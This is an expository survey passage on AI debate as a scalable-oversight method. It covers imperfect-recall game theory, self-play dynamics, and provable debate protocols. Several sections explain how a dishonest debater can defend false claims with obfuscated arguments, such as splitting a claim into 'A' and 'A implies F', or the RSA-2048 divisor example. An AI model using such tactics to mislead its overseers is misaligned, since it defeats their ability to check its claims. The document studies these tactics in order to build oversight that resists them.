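A debater and its frozen copies together form a player with imperfect recall, because each copy answers without knowing what the others have said. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the same reason for studying such players in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, noting that someone can run an AI agent several times in one environment without any copy knowing what another has just learned.

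*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) also covers games in which the side arguing "no" forgets, or both sides do. The players again choose their strategies without seeing each other's. Feigenbaum calls the result for two forgetful players "almost-tight". *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) gives the limits for two forgetful players and describes each as a team whose members cannot talk to each other.

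| What the players see and remember | Problems the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
| Both remember everything they see, but each may see only part of the game | EXP |
| Only the side arguing "yes" forgets | NEXP |
| Only the side arguing "no" forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | At least EXP^NP, and at most the problems that lie in both Σ₂EXP and Π₂EXP |

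The last row corrects the derivation for ordered tables. If the side arguing "no" sees its opponent's table before choosing its own, Σ₂EXP is the right class. If each side chooses without seeing the other's table, Σ₂EXP and Π₂EXP are both only upper bounds.

Both limits follow from a sampling argument. Suppose the right answer is yes and the side arguing "yes" can draw its table from a distribution that wins at least two-thirds of the time against every opposing table. A list of exponentially many tables sampled from that distribution will do almost as well against every opposing table, so a machine can guess the list instead of the distribution. Deciding whether there is a list that does this well against every opposing table is a Σ₂EXP problem. The same argument for the side arguing "no" gives Π₂EXP.

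The lower bound, EXP^NP, is the same class that the alphabetical example reaches by letting the debaters inspect each other's tables after both have committed. In the 1995 games, the players never see each other's tables, so the referee has to test the tables for flaws itself.

### Tossing coins once or at every question

Frozen copies can randomise in two ways. If they use a shared seed to draw one whole answer table, they are playing what game theorists call a mixed strategy, in which a player picks a complete plan at random before the game. If each copy samples its own answer, they are playing a behavioural strategy, in which a player randomises separately at every decision.

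For players with perfect recall, the choice between mixed and behavioural strategies makes no difference. A player has perfect recall if, whenever it cannot tell two situations apart, its own earlier observations and choices were the same in both. Every mixed strategy then has a behavioural strategy that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and vice versa. Harold Kuhn proved this theorem in 1953, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) states it.

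The theorem depends on the player remembering its earlier answers. Suppose a player's plan is either "red, then blue" or "blue, then red", with equal odds. A player who remembers can toss a coin for the first colour and then name the other one. A copy that never saw the first answer has to toss its own coin, so the two colours match half the time, which never happens under the original plan.

Tewolde and colleagues show how this can affect a competitive game with their "forgetful penalty shoot-out", a variation on a game by Philipp Wichardt. A footballer chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

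A goal counts as 1 and anything else as 0. If the shooter tosses a fair coin at each decision, she chooses left twice a quarter of the time and right twice a quarter of the time. She then scores a quarter of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives, and no other odds guarantee her more. The goalkeeper's best guarantee also comes from tossing a fair coin, but this only limits the shooter to scoring half the time, because she can avoid contradicting herself by always choosing left.

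This game has no equilibrium. The shooter can score at least half the time against any odds the goalkeeper chooses, by sticking to the better side, but once the shooter's odds are fixed, the goalkeeper can hold her to a quarter or less. So at least one of them can always do better by changing strategy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the two players' guarantees are equal. They would be equal here if the shooter could toss one coin and remember the result, because she could then guarantee one half herself.

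Flipping separate coins can also succeed where every shared plan fails. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driver who passes three identical motorway exits and cannot remember whether she has already passed one. In their version, she earns 6 for taking the third exit and nothing otherwise. A fixed plan earns nothing, because she would either leave at the first exit or never leave. If she drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit, she earns 6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.89 on average. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting absentmindedness. It arises in cross-examination when the judge puts the same question to several copies. It explains why copies that sampled afresh could pass a test of all six edges that no fixed colouring could pass.

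### Two teams of two

Barnes and colleagues suspected that their rock-paper-scissors game between two teams of two had no equilibrium, and that cross-examination might make training unstable for the same reason. The game has three rules:

- All four players are copies of each other.
- Both players on a team must play the same move, or the team loses.
- Teammates have no way to coordinate without the other team knowing.

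They give no proof, but a short one exists. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and the game is a draw if neither team's moves match. Suppose teammates choose their moves at random and independently, with any probabilities, and their moves fail to match with probability m.

Suppose this team plays three simple opponents: one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. When the teammates' moves match, the team beats one opponent, loses to one and draws with one. When they don't match, it loses to all three. Its average result over the three is therefore −m, so if m is above zero, at least one of them beats it on average. With separate coins, m is zero only if both teammates always play the same fixed move, and then the opponent that always plays the counter-move beats them. Every strategy therefore loses to some other strategy.

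In an equilibrium, both teams would have to break even, because a losing team could break even by copying the other team's odds. But a team that is breaking even could do better by switching to the strategy that beats its opponent. So there is no equilibrium, as Barnes and colleagues suspected.

A secret shared seed changes this. Teammates who hold the same random number can use it to pick rock, paper or scissors with equal odds, then both play that move. No opponent can do better than break even against them. The same approach works in every finite game, since an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists. Zheng and colleagues point out that players who forget may be unable to play such an equilibrium, because it requires them to coordinate across decisions. Copies of a computer program can coordinate this way because someone can save the seed with the program.

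### Keeping the seed secret, and for how long

The seed restores the guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but it also hides the answer table from the critic. If questioning the copies cannot locate the flaw, the liar usually wins.

The 1995 theorems do not remove this problem from the clause protocol, because the known tests for a secret table rely on algebra, which cannot be used when the rule is a person's judgement.

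Revealing the seed after the save still works when the judge can question both debaters, as long as the people running the debate save both at the same moment. Neither debater can then choose its table in response to the other's, so mixed strategies still give an equilibrium. Similarly, a team playing rock-paper-scissors needs to keep its move secret only until the other team has chosen. Debaters who are saved again in a later round need new seeds, because the old ones are public.

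In some debates, the honest side doesn't need to keep its strategy secret. In the alphabetical example, the honest debater has one table that beats every table its opponent could choose, so it loses nothing by announcing that table in advance. The same is true of an honest claimant with a satisfying assignment. In these cases, honest play is an equilibrium without randomising. Rock-paper-scissors is unstable because the best move depends on what the other team does, and a debate has the same problem only if its rules sometimes make the correct side guess.

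### What training by self-play can find

Self-play trains a model by having it compete against copies of itself and adjusting it towards whatever wins. The adjustments are usually small changes made to improve the result, a weaker goal than finding an equilibrium.

The matching solution concept is the "CDT equilibrium", named after causal decision theory. In a CDT equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its choice at any one decision and nowhere else. Tewolde and colleagues report that every game with imperfect recall has at least one CDT equilibrium, even if it has no ordinary (Nash) equilibrium. These are also the points at which gradient-based training can no longer raise the expected score by following its slope.

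In the rock-paper-scissors game, such a point exists when all four players choose each move with probability 1/3. A single player gains nothing by favouring rock, because its teammate still matches it a third of the time, but teammates who both favour rock match more often. Against opponents who choose each move equally often at random, a team's average score is its chance of matching minus 1/3. The score is zero when the teammates also play this way, about 0.04 when both play rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, and 0.67 when they always play rock.

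Random play is therefore the worst strategy for identical teammates against random opponents, although the slope there is exactly zero. Since the copies share their parameters, any small accidental lean towards rock makes them match more often, and training would reinforce it. Once everyone leans towards rock, paper does better, and then scissors. Training could repeat this cycle indefinitely. This is a prediction from a toy game, and real debates may behave differently.

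Training can also settle on the wrong convention. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a forgetful player makes two decisions. Going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and going one way and then the other pays least. If the player always goes left, changing either decision alone lowers the payoff, so always going left is a CDT equilibrium. This would be true even if going right twice paid a million. An honest debater's copies could similarly get stuck interpreting an ambiguous phrase in a way that makes their argument harder to defend.

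No fast general method is likely to avoid such traps. The table gives the main results of Tewolde and colleagues and the earlier work they build on. Difficulty in the table is relative to the size of the game tree, which lists every way the game could go.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether one forgetful player can reach a target score, within a fixed margin of error | NP-complete |
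| Decide whether a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium or not even an approximate one | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Find an approximate CDT equilibrium for one player | Polynomial time, if moderate precision is enough |
| Find an approximate CDT equilibrium for several players | As hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games (PPAD-complete) |

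The second result holds even if no player ever faces the same decision twice, so forbidding repeated questions would not make the task easier. A debate's game tree is exponentially larger than its transcript. If the debaters exchange 40 bits, the tree has about 1.1 trillion endings, even without counting the copies' answers.

Faster algorithms make CDT equilibria easier to reach. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 61 problems with one forgetful player, including problems about testing AI agents in simulation. Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum, failed on all but tiny cases. Regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to how much better the player would have done by using it, often converged orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, with final scores that were at least as good and often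 better. However, regret matching guarantees only a CDT equilibrium, and the tests had no opponent, so they don't show whether it would stop competing debaters from cycling through strategies without settling.

Zheng and colleagues have a method for small games that either finds a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies or certifies that none exists. It writes the players' expected scores as polynomials in their probabilities and solves a series of increasingly accurate approximations. For almost all games, it finishes after finitely many steps, but the steps quickly get larger. With 100 probabilities, the third approximation uses a matrix with 176,851 rows. The rock-paper-scissors game has only 12 probabilities, so a designer could use the method to look for instability in a toy version of a debate's rules before training anything on them.

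## What can debaters with limited computing power establish?

Debaters with limited computing power can reliably settle a question if one of them can write out the whole argument, or if the argument would still hold with a few errors in it. These are the only two known cases, and both cover far less than NEXP.

The NEXP result assumes debaters with much more computing power. The honest claimant has to answer from a witness that may have 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the honest critic has to find one false clause among at least as many clauses. The judge's job is easier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that the judge can settle very hard problems while reading very little.

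Barnes and Christiano revised their hopes later in 2020. In *Debate update*, they concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is like NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking the short witness and may occasionally be wrong.

Such debates cannot go further. Suppose the honest claimant needs only a short witness and polynomial time, and the honest critic also runs in polynomial time. A judge who received the witness could run both debaters' programs, copies included, to see who wins. If the claim is true, the honest claimant beats every critic, including the honest one. If it is false, the honest critic wins whatever witness the claimant starts from. The judge therefore needs only the witness. A debate can still greatly reduce the judge's time and the number of questions put to people, and most work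 since 2020 has aimed to do this.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

The OpenAI team called this difficulty the "long computation problem" in its 2020 writeup. In its example, the honest debater can prove that a string with some property exists, but the proof does not produce the string. The dishonest debater claims that no such string exists and splits this into two claims, that no string starting with 0 has the property and that no string starting with 1 has it. At least one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. If exactly one 100-bit string has the property, an honest debater who picks a half at random at each split has about one chance in 10³⁰ of reaching it. On every other path, the dishonest debater ends up defending a true statement.

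Even the game of counting primes by halves can fail this way. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only in short intervals and have to estimate in longer ones. A dishonest debater who overstates the total by eight can split the excess evenly between the two halves in every round. After 20 rounds there are about a million intervals, and the dishonest debater's count is wrong in roughly eight of them. An honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge each time reaches a wrong count about once in 130,000 debates.

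Barnes and Christiano call these "obfuscated arguments". Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors because a fast test shows that it is not prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. To pick out a false half of that claim every time, the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048.

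The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake that nobody can locate. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano admit that this example is too easy. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. But as far as they could tell, all the physics questions they were studying allowed obfuscated arguments that a judge could not distinguish from honest ones.

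They also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can split each claim again. After 20 rounds, one claim in about a million is false, but the debater has written only the claims along a single branch.

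### Why a consistent answer table does not help

Barnes and Christiano kept cross-examination in their rules because it deals with ambiguity, which helps a debater who has not settled on a position. It does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which work even when a debater's position is completely fixed.

In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest debater's copies can answer "no" whenever anyone asks whether a particular number divides RSA-2048. They are then a perfect fixed oracle, because they never contradict each other and neither context nor sampling changes their answers. The critic knows every answer in advance, and the judge can check any of them with one division. But the critic has to find the only wrong answer among about 10³⁰⁸, one for each possible divisor up to the square root. Revealing a secret seed would not help, because the answers don't depend on one.

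In the clause protocol, a true clause is very weak evidence for the claim if the critic cannot search the table. Letting the critic win just by asserting that a flaw exists somewhere would be no better, because long honest arguments would lose too. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments about physics as trees of statements. Each tree had about 30 statements and was less than half filled in, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident in a statement to side with the honest debater.

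### Writing out the whole computation

Barnes and Christiano note that if the debaters have enough computing power to check every step, they could write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human look for flaws. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also relies on a full written argument, but it uses a critic so that the judge has to check only one step.

The claimant writes out a transcript of all T steps, and the critic picks one step for the judge to check. Each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, while the judge needs only time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to a person.

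The factor log T is the number of bits needed to specify a position in the transcript. For a billion steps, a position takes 30 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. If the disputed step sends a 1,600-bit question to a person, listing the positions of those bits takes about 48,000 bits, while the transcript has a billion entries.

The proof is short. A correct transcript passes the judge's check at whichever step the critic names. If the claim is false, the honest critic also runs the program and finds the first entry that differs from a correct run. All the earlier entries are correct, so this entry cannot follow from them, and the judge rejects it.

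Finding the flaw therefore takes the critic about as much computing power as doing the computation, so the dishonest debater cannot hide the flaw in a part of the argument that the critic is unable to work out.

This protocol uses only the part of the definition of cross-examination that lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. Nobody questions a copy, despite the phrase "with cross-examination" in the theorem. In the paper's protocol without cross-examination, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation and the judge has to read full memory states, which takes time proportional to S log T, where S is the memory the program uses and T is the number of steps. For a billion steps, the judge would read about 30 complete memory states.

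If a computation is short enough to write out, a written transcript works better than frozen copies. Its entries do not change with the wording of a question, the context or random sampling, and the critic can search the text instead of predicting it. A transcript of 2⁴⁰ steps fills 137 gigabytes, which is feasible, whereas one of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would fill about 10²⁹ bytes. Frozen copies can represent a table of that size without writing it down, but a critic with limited computing power may then be unable to find a bad entry.

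Even much shorter computations may be too long to write out in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system may be unable to produce such a long version even when the version it can judge itself is short. In the 2023 protocol for claims with a witness, the honest debaters also receive the witness as part of their input, so the theorem covers checking a witness but not finding one.

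### Random numbers from independent copies

The paper's main theorem allows for people who do not always give the same answer. In the paper's example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, one step is to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The claimant states the probability that a person would say yes, such as 75%. The step's answer is then "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.75, and "no" otherwise.

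The debaters add the answers of two independent copies, one of each debater, and keep only the fractional part of the sum (addition modulo 1), so that neither side controls the result. If the critic's copy answers 0.83 and the claimant's copy answers 0.45, the sum is 1.28 and the result is 0.28, so the step's outcome is "yes".

If the claimant could predict the 0.83, it could have its own copy answer 0.05, which would make the result 0.88 and the step "no". The copies therefore must not see each other's numbers, and a critic whose copies always gave the same number would let the claimant control the result.

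If the critic disputes the stated probability, the judge has to ask people the question many times. How many depends on K, which measures the computation's sensitivity: if every probability of a "yes" from a person shifts by at most δ, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" shifts by less than Kδ. The protocol sets d = 150K and uses 192 × d² × ln 100 answers. For K = 1, this gives:

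192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

In the caffeine example, the judge would need that many opinions about one study. For K = 10, it would need about two billion.

The number is so large because a dishonest claimant can misstate every step slightly. The protocol must keep these errors below 1/d so that together they shift the final probability by less than 1/150. For K = 1, the judge rules against the claimant if the measured frequency differs from the stated probability by 1/600 or more. The paper uses a cautious formula for sampling error, but a normal approximation suggests that about two million answers would give the same accuracy. People answer these questions only during training. When the system is in use, its operators trust the claimant's output unless the critic points out a flaw.

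The theorem counts a claim as true if the computation outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and as false if that probability is at most 1/3. The correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, so a dishonest claimant facing an honest critic wins with probability at most 2/5. The 2/5 is the sum of 1/3 for the computation's own randomness, 1/150 for small misstatements, and 1/25 and 1/50 for sampling errors that mislead the judge or the critic.

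Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the printed protocol. They advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the code, the formal proof focuses on correctness and measures time only by the number of oracle questions.

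The Lean version also shows that the protocol can work without copies. In the code posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), the random draw is a fixed part of the protocol. The people running a debate could likewise use an ordinary random number generator.

### Letting the critic be uncertain

The 2023 protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring a full transcript. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) returns to splitting a claim into sub-claims but no longer requires the critic to find the false one. The critic, called the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The claimant then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

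Suppose the claimant splits the claim "this number has no factors" into ten smaller claims, each covering one interval of possible factors. One interval contains a factor that neither debater can find. The critic gives each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. The claimant will probably pick an interval where its claim is true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the claimant splits that interval into ten again, the error falls to about 0.01. The claimant's reward is proportional to the critic's error, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

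A critic that does this well exists for every claimant strategy, but the proof gives no practical way to build it. The proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers and corrects them whenever the claimant could tell them from the truth. These corrections require knowing the truth, which would take exponential computing power. The proof shows only that the finished critic would not be too large. Its size grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99.

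An honest claimant also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend too heavily on a few sub-claims. A split into sub-claims is ρ-stable if changing each answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Without this condition, a dishonest critic could be slightly wrong about every sub-claim and badly wrong about the conclusion. An honest claimant that cannot find a stable argument may lose even though its claim is true. An unstable argument gives a dishonest claimant no advantage, because the protection against false claims does not depend on stability.

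The July 2026 revision corrected a definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also assumes a Stackelberg game, in which the claimant commits to a strategy first and the critic then chooses a reply.

This protocol uses something like a frozen copy. In the last round, it runs the claimant without the rest of the debate in its context to get the few disputed bits of the underlying proof. A person then judges those bits. Like an answer table, the full proof need not be written out, but its length is only polynomial.

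### Checking one sub-claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments:

1. The claimant splits its claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the claimant loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The debaters then split that sub-claim in the same way.
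4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining statement.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the claimant must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 (about 26%) chance of picking one the claimant is wrong about. The sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, just under 4. If the claimant says that only 50 papers are sound and support the claim, one mistake is enough to reverse the majority, and the sensitivity rises to 50.

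The same idea works for other ways of combining sub-claims. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims is the sensitivity ρ, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. If the conclusion is false, the claimant's wrong answers form such a set, because correcting them changes the conclusion. A critic who uses the weights with the smallest total, and picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to them, therefore finds a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

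The critic does not need to know which answer is wrong. An argument with five rounds and 99 sub-claims per round has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final statements. If the sensitivity is 4, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Running about 4,700 debates raises that probability to 99%, and each debate needs only one human judgement.

The theorem assumes that human judgement is a fixed function, so an honest claimant who can predict it wins every time. Random human errors would weaken this guarantee. If people misjudged one final statement in a thousand, an honest claimant would have about a 99% chance of losing at least one of 4,700 debates. The judge could not solve this by tolerating a few losses, because someone defending a false claim might lose just as rarely.

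Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, so neither debater needs to know what the other will do. The honest claimant wins against any critic, and the same random picks by the critic work against any dishonest claimant. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect such a game to be much easier to train than one in which the critic's best strategy depends on the claimant's.

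Arguments in which every step matters do not qualify. If a conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, its sensitivity is 99, and picking at random is no better than searching blindly. This rules out the obfuscated argument about factors, but it also rules out an honest mathematical proof split into its steps. The robust computations of Chen and colleagues do qualify. If 1% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the sensitivity is at most 100.

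### A lower limit on the search

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They combine the judge and an honest critic into one checker, give it the whole tree of sub-claims, and let it exchange any number of messages with the claimant. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker that consults human judgement m times can tell a true claim from some false one with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ.

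For five rounds with a sensitivity of 4, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 1,004 consultations. The proof uses a set of final answers that the checker rarely consults but whose reversal would change the conclusion. Unless the checker consults one of them, it gets the same information whether the claim is true or false.

The new limit is consistent with the 2023 theorem, in which the judge asks people only a constant number of questions, because the limit also counts the critic's consultations. In practice, these are the critic's predictions of what people would say. With a full transcript of the 99-way argument, the judge might need only one human answer, but the critic would have to work through all 9.5 billion final statements.

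None of these protocols reaches NEXP with debaters of limited power, and they give up different things:

| Protocol | Does it use frozen copies? | What it gives up compared with NEXP |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript (2023) | No | Computations and witnesses too long to write out |
| Full transcript with random human answers (2023) | Only for random numbers, which another source could supply | The same, and computations too sensitive to small changes in people's answers |
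| Prover-estimator debate (2025, revised 2026) | Yes, in the last round | Exponentially long proofs, unstable arguments and a guarantee for each question |
| Random sub-claims (2026) | No | Exponentially large arguments and arguments too sensitive to a few errors |

Stability makes the search shorter, but not short enough for NEXP. With 99 sub-claims per round and a sensitivity of 4, the number of debates grows roughly as the argument's size to the power 0.3. An argument with 2⁴⁰⁰ final statements would need about 10³⁶ debates.

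Going further would require using something about human judgement besides its answers, or making better use of the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but think a weaker assumption about it might help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of arguments that fail if any step is wrong, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.
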